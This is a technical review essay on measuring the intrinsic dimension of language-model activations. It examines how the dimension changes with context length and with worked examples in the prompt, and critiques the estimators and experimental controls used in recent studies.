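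Near-duplicates are harder to notice. In a 20-dimensional cloud, the average of ln μ should be 0.05. If 1% of the points have a near copy a thousand times closer than their next neighbour, ln μ for each of those points is ln 1,000, or 6.9. This raises the average to about 0.12 and lowers the estimate from 20 to 8.4. Trimming the largest ratios would correct the estimate here, but not in a collection where a third of the texts share boilerplate.

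### Points that form no manifold

All these estimators assume that the points lie on or near a manifold, a shape that looks flat when we zoom in far enough, but they return a number even when this assumption is false. For example, one of the methods that Datseris and colleagues tested gave apparently significant low dimensions for stock market prices.

A language model's activations can't fill out a manifold, because texts consist of separate tokens with nothing halfway between them. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, accept this and treat the estimate as the dimension a manifold would have if the points had come from it. That seems reasonable if the points behave like a sample from a manifold.

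The vectors that a model looks up for tokens, before it processes any context, do not seem to lie on a manifold. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) counted how many other tokens lie within a given distance of each token. On a manifold without sharp bends, plotting the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of the distance should give a straight line whose slope is the dimension. They found significant changes in the slope in all four models they examined (GPT2, Llemma7B, Mistral7B and Pythia6.9B). In all but Pythia, the slope sometimes increased with distance, which also rules out a looser kind of structure that allows the dimension to fall at larger scales.

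These results are about stored vectors, not activations. Robinson and colleagues also prove that longer contexts don't reliably remove the irregularities, but their proof treats a text as a sequence of stored vectors side by side. It doesn't describe the cloud of points after attention has mixed information between tokens.

If the dimension varies from place to place, a single figure for the whole cloud is misleading. TwoNN averages ln μ, which has an expected value of 1/d, so regions of low dimension have more influence on the estimate. A cloud with half its points in a 5-dimensional region and half in a 50-dimensional region would give an estimate of about 9. If the second region had 500 dimensions instead, the estimate would rise only to 9.9.

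### When linear and nonlinear dimension disagree

Lee and colleagues compared TwoNN with a linear measure, the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 99% of the variance. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 slots, each with 50 possible words. In one version they chose the word for each slot independently. In others they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, which left six, four or three free choices per sentence. They also made copies of each set with the words in each sentence shuffled. For each set they took the last-token activations of 10,000 sentences in nine models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

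The intrinsic dimension was in the tens, while the linear dimension was around a thousand. In larger models, the linear dimension rose in proportion to the length of the activation vector, but the intrinsic dimension hardly changed. Both were higher when the sentences had more free choices. Shuffling the words, however, lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear dimension reflects the surface variety of the text and the intrinsic dimension reflects its meaning. To check this, they compressed each set of sentences with gzip, a file-compression program that doesn't take meaning into account. In seven of the nine models, the linear dimension correlated at 0.86 or higher with the compressed file size. The correlation for the intrinsic dimension was between −0.36 and 0.05.

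A change in the final words could also explain part of the drop. The unshuffled sentences always end in one of 50 occupations, but the shuffled ones can end in any of several hundred words, so each final word occurs much less often. In Osman and colleagues' experiments, having fewer examples of each word was enough to lower the intrinsic dimension, as long as each point's neighbours were mostly from the same word. This probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since Cheng, Doimo and colleagues saw the same drop in ordinary text from a model's training data, where shuffling should barely change the mix of final words. The link to meaning is plausible, but an experiment that kept the final word fixed would test it better.

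Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, and were puzzled that it was lower than the TwoNN estimate, since a shape can't have more intrinsic dimensions than the flat space that contains it. The participation ratio can still be lower because it gives little weight to low-variance directions, as with the long flat ribbon.

### Which comparisons hold up

To compare activations at position 50 with those at position 500, researchers should use the same number of texts, the same estimator and number of neighbours, and a similar mix of tokens, then repeat the comparison with other numbers of neighbours. If the same position has the higher dimension every time, the number of neighbours is unlikely to explain the difference. If the order changes, as it did for CelebA and CIFAR-100, which position has the higher dimension depends on the scale of measurement.

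Checking a dimension estimate against a second estimator is useful only if the two can fail in different ways. In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) computed TwoNN estimates from 5,000 prompts per task and found that they correlated with maximum-likelihood estimates. Lee and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly identical results. But the methods have almost the same formula and make the same assumption about density, so they would probably agree even if both were wrong. GRIDE at a larger scale or a correlation dimension would be a stronger check, although *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that different estimators can capture different aspects of a point cloud and that their values aren't directly comparable.

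Schulte and Rügamer argue that even relative comparisons between layers fail. Nearly every component of a neural network can stretch distances only by a limited factor, and they prove that a map of this kind can't increase intrinsic dimension. Since estimates usually rise through the early layers, they conclude that the estimates can't be tracking the true value. This argument is convincing for image networks, where each layer's activations depend only on those of the layer before. They also apply it to language models, but it seems weaker there because the last token's activation also draws on the activations of earlier tokens. If every prompt ends in a colon, the last-token activations all start at the same point, and their dimension has to rise as attention brings in the context. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons between positions at the same layer. Still, the argument is a good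 reason to treat a higher estimate as a difference in how points are arranged at one scale rather than as a count of new coordinates.

Absolute values are much less reliable. They can be right when the dimension is low and the data are well behaved. Pope and colleagues generated images of dogs with an image model, letting only ten of its 128 inputs vary, and their estimates converged to around ten. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, when the number of free choices per sentence went from three to twelve, the estimate rose by about 25. It rose, as it should, but by much more than the nine added choices, perhaps because it takes several coordinates to tell 50 words apart. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* reports values between 5 and 38 for models with ambient dimensions of 768 to 4,096, and suggests that all these models compress language into a similarly small space. But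 the estimators underestimate more as the true dimension rises, so they could also give similar low values for clouds with very different true dimensions.

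## Whether dimension grows as a text gets longer

The main evidence that dimension grows with context comes from clouds of activations across many texts, while the main evidence that it shrinks comes from short stretches within single texts. Both could be true of the same model, but the growth result also has some simpler explanations that are important to consider.

### The rise across texts

Lubana and colleagues ran texts from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, through Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, the U-statistic of the cloud across texts rose steadily with position. They conclude that activations get "denser" as a text goes on, meaning that later activations hold more information and take more concepts to explain.

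For comparison, they built a surrogate by shuffling the activations among the positions within each text, using a different random order for each text, so a text's 400th activation might end up in position 3. The surrogate's U-statistic was nearly constant.

The shuffled curve had to be flat, because after the shuffle the activations at each position are a random sample from all positions. Those at position 3 and position 300 therefore have the same distribution and, apart from noise, the same dimension. The surrogate does show that the rise isn't a quirk of the formula, because the same activations give a flat curve once they lose their order. But it doesn't explain why the real curve rises. Anything that makes dimension rise with position would give the same result, even if it had nothing to do with the text's content.

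The height of the surrogate's curve doesn't mean much either, because each of its clouds combines activations from every position. If early activations filled 50 directions and late ones filled another 50, the surrogate would have a dimension of about 100 throughout, even though the activations at no single position did.

### Simpler explanations for the rise

Part of the rise may come from the start-of-text marker, which fixes the U-statistic at 1 in the first position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) confirmed in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B that the marker's activation was identical across eight differently worded prompts at every layer they measured (*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*).

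The marker affects later tokens too. Some attention heads give it most of their weight, and since it never changes, these heads add almost the same vector to later activations whatever the text is about. Ruscio and colleagues measured this at position 64 in Llama-3.2-1B by comparing what each head added in different texts. The average cosine between texts was 0.66 for the tenth of heads that attended most to the marker and 0.14 for the tenth that attended least.

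These heads supply a common direction, which lowers an uncentred measure like the U-statistic. If they attend to the marker less as other tokens accumulate, the common direction will weaken, and the U-statistic will rise even though the activations don't vary in any new direction. Testing this requires measurements at more than one position. Qwen-2.5-3B would be a good model to test, because it has no automatic marker and its first token differs from text to text. In that model, the heads that attended most to the first token were no more consistent between texts than the others (0.40 against 0.49).

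Attention also works differently near the start of a text. A head's weights always add up to 1, and they are spread over three tokens at the third position but 500 at the 500th. Ruscio and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in attention scores depends on a token's absolute position, after accounting for the distance between tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B it was about 30% for the first five positions, 3% for positions 12 to 24, and 0.3% beyond position 200. The pattern was similar in Mistral and Qwen models, but the team didn't test Gemma. A graph that left out the first 25 tokens would omit most of the effect.

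The texts themselves may also become less alike as they go on. If each one starts at the beginning of a document, the early positions will contain many titles, headers and licence notices, which resemble one another more than the middles of documents do. The cloud of activations would then widen with position even if context had no effect on the activations.

Finally, the trend rests on one measure, the U-statistic. Lubana and colleagues rejected the better-known estimators because they needed too much computation or saturated. Computation shouldn't rule out TwoNN, which needs about 50 million distances per position for 10,000 texts, a small job for a modern machine. Saturation is the harder problem. A saturated estimator gives a flat curve whether or not the true dimension is growing, so the failed attempts neither confirm the trend nor count as evidence against it.

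Each of these explanations suggests a control:

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Subtract the mean separately at each position | Whether a weakening common direction causes the rise |
| Leave out at least the first 25 tokens | Whether the rise comes from the start marker and the first few positions |
| Begin each text at a random point in its document | Whether the openings of documents are simply more alike |
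| Shuffle the words before the model reads them | Whether the rise needs coherent text |
| Repeat the measurement with GRIDE at several scales | Whether the rise depends on the U-statistic |

The surrogate shuffles the activations. Shuffling the words instead would give the model real tokens in a meaningless order, and each activation would stay at the position where the model computed it. If the U-statistic rose just as much on this text, the growth would have little to do with the model's understanding of what it had read. If it rose much less, the claim that later activations contain more concepts would be much better supported.

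### How much of a new activation is already in the context

Lubana and colleagues also tested how well earlier activations predict the current one. They measured how much of the current activation's variance lies in the space spanned by the preceding activations in the same text, this time after subtracting a mean. With 500 preceding tokens, the share was as high as 80%, and they concluded that context explains most of the variance.

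The plot of this result also shows a baseline, which can be compared with what chance alone would give. If the variance were spread evenly across all 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain 500/2,304 of it, or about 22%. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the share would be about 12%.

But real activations vary unevenly, so 22% is too low a baseline. Suppose half of the variance lay in just 50 directions and the other half were spread evenly over the rest. Any 500 activations, even from unrelated texts, would cover most of those 50 directions and about a fifth of the remainder, and so account for roughly 56% of the variance. The best comparison would use 500 activations from other texts. Any variance that the text's own context explained beyond what those explain would be due to the context. The share explained also has to rise,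 more or less, as the window gets longer, because each extra token can only enlarge the space.

Even so, if most of token 501's activation lies in the space spanned by the previous 500 activations, it extends that text's cloud only slightly in new directions. The result doesn't limit the dimension of the cloud across texts, because each text's 500 activations span a different space.

### Paths that straighten and narrow

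Hosseini and colleagues looked at short stretches of single texts and found that dimension fell as the context got longer. They used the version of Gemma-2-27B without chat training, and gave it artificial text. They placed 36 common words, such as "apple", "car" and "opera", at random on a six-by-six grid, and generated the text by a random walk, so each word was next to the previous one on the grid. The model never saw the grid and could learn which words were neighbours only from the sequence.

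The team then inserted a new five-word walk either early, between positions 5 and 64, or within the last 64 tokens of a context of up to 1,024. No four-word piece of the new walk had appeared before. The model gave neighbouring and non-neighbouring words similar scores as the next word when the walk came early, but clearly preferred neighbours when it came late, so by then it had learned much of the grid's structure.

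They computed the participation ratio of seven successive activations, the five new words and the two before them, in layers 15 to 25. The ratio was lower in the long context than in the short one, and the average difference was 1.37 times the typical spread within a condition (an effect size of 1.37). If the values follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen stretch from the long context would have a lower ratio than one from the short context about 83% of the time. The difference is large and consistent, though with seven points the ratio can only range from 1 to 6.

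The path from one activation to the next also straightened more in the long context (effect size 0.75), and more of its variance lay along a single direction (effect size 0.93). Hosseini and colleagues drew an arrow from each activation to the next and measured the angle between successive arrows. They counted a path as straightening if its average angle was smaller than in the model's first layer. The angle is 0° for a straight path and about 120° for independent random points in a high-dimensional space. It is 120° rather than 90° for random points because each arrow starts where the previous one ended, so successive arrows tend to point in partly opposite directions.

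Copying doesn't seem to explain this. When the same five-word walk had appeared once near the start of the long context, its path was no straighter than when the walk was new. In a harder version, the walk took place on a hidden four-by-four grid where each location could produce any of four related words, and the context ran to 2,048 tokens. The paths also straightened in this version (1.16), even for steps between words that had never been adjacent in the context (0.6).

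Position or repetition could still explain part of the straightening. The short-context walks came early in the text, where attention works differently, and the long-context walks came late. Each of the 36 words had also appeared about 28 times on average by the end of 1,024 tokens, compared with fewer than two times by position 64. A sequence of the same 36 words in random order would be just as long and repetitive but would have no grid to learn. If its paths straightened too, learning the grid would not be the reason.

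Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the scores the model gave to neighbouring words. But the correlation is based on only five averages, and two quantities that both rise steadily will usually correlate strongly. Hosseini and colleagues note that they didn't intervene on the geometry to see whether it affects the model's predictions.

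Their evidence from natural language is weaker on this question. They ran 600 narrative passages through the model and found that paths straightened most in the middle layers, and much less when they shuffled the words. They list natural language among the settings where more context straightens paths, but this experiment compares coherent text with shuffled text, not short contexts with long ones. In prompts made of worked examples, straightening was inconsistent.

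### How one cloud can widen while the other narrows

A small example shows that the two results don't conflict. Suppose that early in a text an activation depends only on the current word, and that words vary equally along ten perpendicular directions. The cloud of activations then has a participation ratio of 10 across texts and, given enough tokens, within a single text.

Later in each text, the model's activations encode its topic. The topic, which stays the same throughout a text, now accounts for nine tenths of the variance across texts, spread evenly over 100 new directions. The current word accounts for the remaining tenth, which now lies along only two directions because the context has made the next few words more predictable.

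| | Across texts | Within one text |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the text | 10 | 10 |
| Later in the text | 76 | 2 |

The topic is constant within a text, so subtracting the mean removes it, but across texts it is the main source of variation. (The 76 is 1 / (100 × 0.009² + 2 × 0.05²).) Dimension grows sevenfold in the first column and falls by four fifths in the second, so someone who measured only one would miss the opposite change in the other.

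Real activations seem to have a slow-moving part. In stories of up to 100 tokens, Lubana and colleagues separated slow changes along the text from fast ones, and found that the slowest tenth of frequencies held about half the signal's norm. Some of that norm may come from the direction all activations share, which doesn't change at all and wouldn't help to tell texts apart.

A constant topic can't straighten the path by itself, because it cancels out of the difference between consecutive activations. The path straightens only if the part that changes from word to word starts moving in a consistent direction. The grid result therefore shows more than the accumulation of background information.

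### Tokens within a prompt, and the model's loss

The dimensions of the two clouds changed in opposite directions in an experiment on real text. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each text's own cloud for 2,244 texts from the Pile. The activations came from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The dimension peaked in the early to middle layers. Cutting a text into blocks and shuffling them raised the peak, and smaller blocks raised it more.

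Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that shuffling has the opposite effect across texts, using last-token activations. Shuffling therefore spreads out the tokens within each text but draws different texts together. This fits the example above, because without a coherent topic, the tokens in a text have less in common, and a shuffled text about ferries differs less from a shuffled text about cellos.

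Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling a text also raised the average cosine between its tokens, which was closer to zero in coherent text. Higher cosines tend to lower the U-statistic, so on the same activations, shuffling would raise a nearest-neighbour estimate of the dimension but could well lower the U-statistic. This is a good reason to check the growth result with a second estimator.

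They also found that texts with a higher loss, where the model predicts the next tokens less well, have a higher intrinsic dimension. They used only the first 1,024 tokens of each text to keep length from biasing the estimates, so this result doesn't show whether dimension grows as a text gets longer. A model's loss usually falls as it gets further into a text. If dimension within a text follows loss, later stretches should have a lower dimension than earlier ones, as they did on the word grid. But a relationship between different texts need not hold between parts of the same text. For example, a dense legal contract might have a higher loss and a higher dimension than a children's story, whether dimension rises or falls within each.

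### The dimension of a model's predictions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii varied the length of the context but measured the model's predictions instead of its residual stream. They used the 60 longest articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cut to 20,000 tokens each. At every token, they let the model see only a fixed number of preceding tokens. They then computed the correlation dimension of its predictions within each article. Since every context length gives the same number of points, a longer context can't raise the estimate just by adding points.

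The dimension was about 3 with one token of context, rose to about 8 with 32 tokens, and then fell gradually to around 6.5 as the context grew longer. Three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that a little context reveals more of the variety in a text, and that more context then lets the model detect that much of this variety is redundant.

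For 20,000 points, the 2 log₁₀ N rule gives a limit of 8.6. The final value of 6.5 is well below this, but the peak of 8 is close to it. The researchers fit their slope to pairs of points ranging from about the 10th closest to about the 10,000th. At a dimension of 8, this thousandfold range in the number of pairs corresponds to distances that differ only by a factor of 2.4, which is a narrow range for fitting a slope. The true peak may well be higher than 8. The fall to 6.5 would then be larger than it appears, so the sampling limit doesn't explain it.

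Their data also include some much longer contexts. With 512 tokens of context, the 60 articles had an average dimension of 6.31 in Qwen2.5-32B. When the chat-trained version of the model could see everything from the start of each article, the average over the first 10,000 tokens was 5.86. These averages show no sign of growth, but the comparison isn't clean, because the model version and the number of points both changed, and having fewer points can lower the estimate.

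This cloud is within a text, so a fall in dimension at longer contexts agrees with the grid result. This measure could also miss changes in the residual stream. A model can keep information for later that doesn't affect its next prediction, and two activations that differ only in that information would count as the same point here.

### Why a longer context might need more dimensions

One theoretical argument for growth relies on that stored information. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, start from the fact that more context lowers an ideal predictor's loss, by the amount of information the context provides about the next token. They assume that the entropy of the model's activations, which is roughly the amount of information they can carry, rises in proportion to this improvement. The entropy rises by much more than the loss improves,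 because the model also has to keep information for later tokens. In their example, a model that predicts text one letter at a time has read "1 + 2 equal". The next letter is "s", but the model should already be storing the answer, 3.

They illustrate this with a puzzle in which a network reads a string of ones and zeros and is then asked whether two particular digits differ. Because the question comes last, the network has to store an answer to every question whose digits it has seen. With 27 digits visible there are 16 such questions, and the network's internal vectors had 16 directions with substantial variance. With the same cutoff for "substantial", the number of directions also matched the number of questions at the other context lengths.

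Each answer in the puzzle is independent of the rest, so each needs its own direction, but information in ordinary text overlaps heavily. In an article about a ferry strike, for example, the tenth paragraph mostly concerns things the first nine introduced. A model can also store more information without using more dimensions, by placing more distinguishable points along the same curve. The puzzle shows how a longer context could require more dimensions, but not how closely language resembles the puzzle.

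Shi and colleagues then measured real models, using the final-layer activation at the last token of at least 10,000 web texts. They varied the context length by hiding the leftmost tokens. This is a better design than comparing positions 50 and 500 of the same texts, because the last token can stay the same while only the text before it changes. Across context lengths, the correlation between estimated entropy and loss was −0.989 in Llama-3.1-8B, −0.996 in Qwen3-8B-Base, and −0.997 in RecurrentGemma-9B, where they excluded three very short contexts on which the model did badly.

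Entropy can rise without any change in dimension, however. If every activation doubled in size, the entropy of a 4,096-dimensional cloud would rise by more than 2,800 nats (the natural-logarithm equivalent of bits), but its dimension would stay the same. A second analysis, which counted the eigenvalues above a cutoff, is more relevant here. The count rose with context length, and it was close to linear in the loss for cutoffs from 0.002 to 0.25. So a different research group, using a different measure, also found growth in a cloud across texts.

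It has a weakness similar to the first one. The cutoffs apply to relative eigenvalues, which rose by nearly the same proportion throughout the long tail of the spectrum. If "relative" means relative to the largest eigenvalue, as the size of the cutoffs suggests, a drop in that eigenvalue alone would raise all the other relative eigenvalues by the same proportion. The cloud's variance would still have become more even, so its effective dimension would have grown. But this would have happened because one dominant direction weakened, and the model might not be using any new directions.

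The theory also predicts that growth slows. Shi and colleagues found that loss falls towards a floor, with the remaining gap proportional to 1/l^γ for a context of l tokens. If dimension rises linearly as loss falls, it must level off in the same way. With γ = 0.5, 90% of the growth remaining at 100 tokens would have happened by 10,000 tokens, and extending the context to 100,000 would add only about another 7%.

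In a test of longer inputs, Llama-3.1-8B answered questions that were each about one paragraph in a document of close to 16,000 tokens, made by joining separate encyclopedia paragraphs. As the model was allowed to see more of the document, the entropy of its activations, which reflects how spread out they are, kept rising. Its accuracy also rose at first, but began to fall once it could see more than about 6,000 tokens.

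## Dimension and learning from examples in the prompt

Language models usually do better at a task when the prompt includes worked examples. One proposed explanation is that the examples raise the dimension of the model's activations, and that this rise is part of how the model learns the task. Most measurements of this use the cloud of last-token activations across prompts.

Dimension and accuracy might rise together as the prompt gets more examples without one causing the other. Even then, dimension might be a useful indicator, for instance of how many examples to include. To show that rising dimension causes learning, researchers would have to prevent the rise, keep everything else the same, and find that accuracy is lower.

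### A rise that stops after a few examples

Janapati and Ji gave Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B between 0 and 20 examples from three sets of questions: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question). For each number of examples, they ran 5,000 prompts, each with its own final question and its own random draw of examples from a pool of 1,000. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at every layer with TwoNN and averaged the results over layers.

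The dimension usually rose over about the first 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, it peaked at five examples, about where accuracy stopped improving. In five of the six experiments (two models on three sets of questions), the number of examples with the highest dimension also gave peak or near-peak accuracy. Janapati and Ji suggest that the peak could help people choose how many examples to include.

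Five out of six is weaker evidence than it sounds, because accuracy tends to level off. Suppose it stopped improving at five examples in every experiment. Seven of the ten example counts tested were five or more, so picking a count at random for each experiment would give near-peak accuracy 70% of the time, and would do so in at least five of six experiments about 42% of the time. The exact position of the peak in dimension may also depend on the estimator. When Janapati and Ji compared TwoNN with a maximum-likelihood estimator that used 50 neighbours, the correlation was 0.7, so the two shared only about half their variation.

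Measuring accuracy directly would also usually be easier. A few hundred questions with known answers give a decent estimate, whereas Janapati and Ji used 5,000 prompts per setting to keep the TwoNN estimates of dimension stable. Dimension would mainly be useful when answers are scarce, since computing it doesn't require the answer to the final question.

Janapati and Ji worried that the plateau might come from reusing examples. With 20 examples per prompt and a pool of 1,000, each example appears in about 100 of the 5,000 prompts, which could make the activations artificially similar. They repeated the experiment on larger sets of questions, with no examples shared between prompts, and again saw a rise followed by a general plateau, so reuse probably isn't the explanation.

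I think the opposite problem is more serious.

Going from zero to five examples adds five random passages to each prompt. The prompts then differ from one another in more ways, so dimension could rise even if the model learned nothing from the examples. If every prompt contained the same five examples, only the final question would vary, and a rise in dimension would show that the examples had changed how the model represents questions.

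### The comparison with fine-tuning

Janapati and Ji also fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples from each of eight sets of questions. Average accuracy was higher after fine-tuning than with examples in the prompt on all eight sets. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, it was 68% after fine-tuning and 43% with ten examples in the prompt. The dimension of the fine-tuned models' activations stayed close to that of the original models with no examples, and below that of the original models with five or more. A model can therefore do well without high-dimensional activations, though it might still need them when it learns only from the prompt.

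In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B on 9,181 MMLU questions and found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect on dimension. The dimension peaked around layer 16 of 32, at 14 with no examples, 16.5 with five examples, and 21 after fine-tuning. Both groups found that dimension rises between zero and five examples.

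| | Janapati and Ji | Doimo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Random draw from a pool of 1,000 | From the same subject as the question |
| Estimator | TwoNN (1st and 2nd neighbours) | GRIDE (16th and 32nd neighbours) |
| Fine-tuning | 1,000 examples, four passes | Until accuracy was close to that with five examples |
| Highest dimension | Five or more examples | Fine-tuned model |

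Matching the accuracies probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Janapati and Ji's accuracies were nearly matched too. On MMLU, their models averaged 54% after fine-tuning and 52% with five examples. The length of fine-tuning could matter more, since Janapati and Ji found that dimension generally rose in the later stages of training. The scale of measurement might also matter, and running both estimators on the same activations would test that.

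Doimo and colleagues also found that with five examples in the prompt, the activations in an early layer formed 77 clusters, and in 75 of them more than 80% of the questions came from a single subject. Without examples, there were fewer clusters, and their subjects were more mixed. They conclude that the examples help the model identify the subject. But their source has only five examples per subject, so all the five-example prompts about astronomy, for instance, contain the same five examples in some order. This overlap alone could make the activations for a subject cluster together.

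### Templates straighten but answers don't

Within a single prompt, the path of activations changes most where the text is most repetitive. Hosseini and colleagues had found that paths straighten during long walks on a word grid. They also gave Gemma-2-27B prompts with eight worked examples. In one task, each example named a country and then its capital. They measured straightness separately for the question, the answer, and the fixed template between them (a line break and "A:").

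The template straightened steadily as examples accumulated. The questions became much less straight after the first example, then changed little. The straightness of the answers did not change significantly, even though the researchers included only prompts that the model answered correctly. On a set of multiple-choice riddles, the list of options straightened between the first and eighth examples, while the answers became less straight.

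Straightening here seems to reflect familiarity with the format more than skill at the task. A dimension computed over all the tokens in a prompt could also reflect the format more than the task, because the template appears in every example. But straightness and dimension are different measures, and Hosseini and colleagues report the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, only for the grid walks.

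### A graph in two directions

Learning can also show up as structure in just a few directions. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) arranged 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk between neighbouring words. They averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted the averages along their top two principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they varied most. After enough context, the words lay in a rough grid. Hosseini and colleagues based their larger grid on this one.

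Another experiment put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order. The top two components still showed the normal weekly order, and the next two showed the new ring. With enough context, the model predicted the new neighbours well. In this case, learning appears to have added directions and left the old structure in place.

For the unrelated words, the plot doesn't show whether dimension rose or fell, because a plot of two components always has two dimensions. A toy model in Arditi (2026), *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, starts with 16 random vectors, one for each word, and adds to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step makes the grid appear in the top two components. If we treat the original vectors as perpendicular and equally long, the participation ratio falls from 15 to about 8.4, and the top two components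 hold about 37% of the variance. So the grid can be clearly visible in two components while the effective dimension is still around eight.

Arditi argues that the grid in the real model is a by-product of some attention heads copying information from the previous token. In a random walk, that token is always a neighbour of the current one, so averaging over many occurrences mixes each word with its neighbours. The model can predict the next word without a map of the grid by using "induction heads", which look up what followed the current word earlier in the text.

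To test this, Arditi disabled attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Normally the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 40% but left the grid visible, so the grid was not enough for good predictions. Disabling 32 random heads reduced the probability only to about 85%. Disabling the heads that copy the previous token disrupted both the grid and the predictions, but induction heads rely on those heads too, so this result doesn't show that the predictions depend on the grid. Arditi's account also doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the sequence, even though the copying heads are active from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a theory that may explain the delay, in which activations for the same word converge into tight clusters as the context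 grows.

Park and colleagues had run their own intervention, changing the top two components of the current word's activation to match those of another word. On the grid, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. These directions clearly affect predictions, but they also help distinguish the words from one another, so the model may have treated the current word as a different word without using a map.

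### A subspace that moves and then settles

Lepori and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that models could form a representation of a graph from a random walk but had trouble using it in a later task. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) then tested whether worked examples would help in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*.

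In the task, the model reads a random walk between fruit names on a hidden graph. It then sees a few pairs of fruits that show a move two steps to the right, and has to make the same move from a new fruit. Each shot, or example in the prompt, is a complete solved problem with its own walk, on a graph of the same shape but with the fruits in different places. Three Qwen3 models did better with shots than without on all five graphs, and the gains levelled off as the number of shots approached 32.

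Matsutani and colleagues trained probes to project activations from the final walk into two dimensions (four for one of the graphs) and predict which fruits were neighbours. The probes worked about equally well at every number of shots, so the map didn't get any clearer, but it moved to a different subspace. Probes trained on prompts with shots failed on prompts without them, and the subspaces the probes found overlapped less as the difference in the number of shots grew. The subspace seemed to settle at higher numbers of shots, where each further increase moved it less.

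They also report that the average activation shifted in a direction nearly perpendicular to the map's subspace. This is weaker evidence that the map moved than the probes' failure to transfer, because in a space of 2,560 dimensions a random direction is typically about 88 degrees from any given plane.

Matsutani and colleagues then erased the map from the walk's activations and compared the effect with that of erasing a random subspace of the same size. They repeated the erasure 20 times, retraining the probe each time, because one pass could leave traces of the map elsewhere. Erasing the map lowered the probability of the correct answer more than the random erasure did, and the difference was larger with examples in the prompt than without. The examples therefore seem to make the model rely more on a map it already had. This isn't the whole explanation for the gains, since the model could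 also learn shortcuts such as ruling out some of the candidates.

The experiment shows that performance can improve while a map read from just two directions stays equally accurate. It can't show whether the map's dimension grows, because the researchers chose the number of dimensions for each probe in advance. Comparing dimensions also wouldn't reveal the movement, because shifting or rotating a cloud of points doesn't change its dimension.

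### More information or a clearer task

In one of the two main accounts of how examples could affect dimension, each example adds information, and the activations need more directions to hold it. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) formalizes this account by treating attention to the examples as a temporary change to a weight matrix. Each example contributes a matrix of rank one, so *k* examples produce a change of rank at most *k*, or at most the length of the activation vector if that is smaller.

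This could explain why dimension rises at first, but not why it stops rising so soon. Llama-3-8B's activations have length 4,096, so the limit would allow growth far beyond ten examples. Explaining the plateau requires a further assumption, that later examples mostly repeat what earlier ones provided. The theorem also concerns the change within one prompt, which needn't match the dimension of activations collected across thousands of prompts.

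The other account is that the model uses the examples to identify the task, and that activations for prompts with the same task then become more alike. Janapati and Ji suggest this as a reason for the plateau. In *From Compression to Expression* (2025), adding examples reduced the variance among activations for the same task, relative to the distance between tasks, at every layer. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that dimension itself fell. They asked models to sort sentences into five emotions and averaged the activations over each sentence. Examples lowered the participation ratio of the activations for each emotion in the early to middle layers.

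But prompts can become more alike without any change in dimension. Dimension falls only if the cloud of activations shrinks more in some directions than in others. This account also doesn't explain why dimension rises with the first few examples.

Combining the accounts would explain both the rise and the plateau, with new information dominating at first and task recognition later. But an explanation with one effect that raises dimension and another that lowers it can fit almost any curve. A better test would pair every question with many different sets of examples. Averaging the activations for each question over the sets would isolate the variation due to the questions, and averaging the activations for each set over the questions would isolate the variation due to the examples. As the number of examples grows, the variation due to the examples should gain directions if information from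 the examples drives the rise, but shrink if the model is mainly recognising the task.

The answer may differ between tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small models on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. Some models learned to recognise which of the training processes had produced a sequence, while others learned to estimate the statistics of any process from the sequence. The two abilities used different circuits, and which one a model learned depended partly on how many processes it saw in training. Naming a country's capital may be closer to recognition, and learning an invented graph closer to estimation.

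### Testing whether dimension matters

Accuracy can change a lot while the geometry hardly changes. Kirsanov and colleagues found that with five examples in the prompt, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples they chose. Yet the categories were about equally separable in the final layer, and the geometry of the best and worst runs looked nearly the same at every layer. They attribute the failures mainly to a mismatch between the activations and the output layer. This shows that a favourable arrangement of activations isn't enough for high accuracy. It doesn't rule out a role for dimension, because separability depends on more than dimension.

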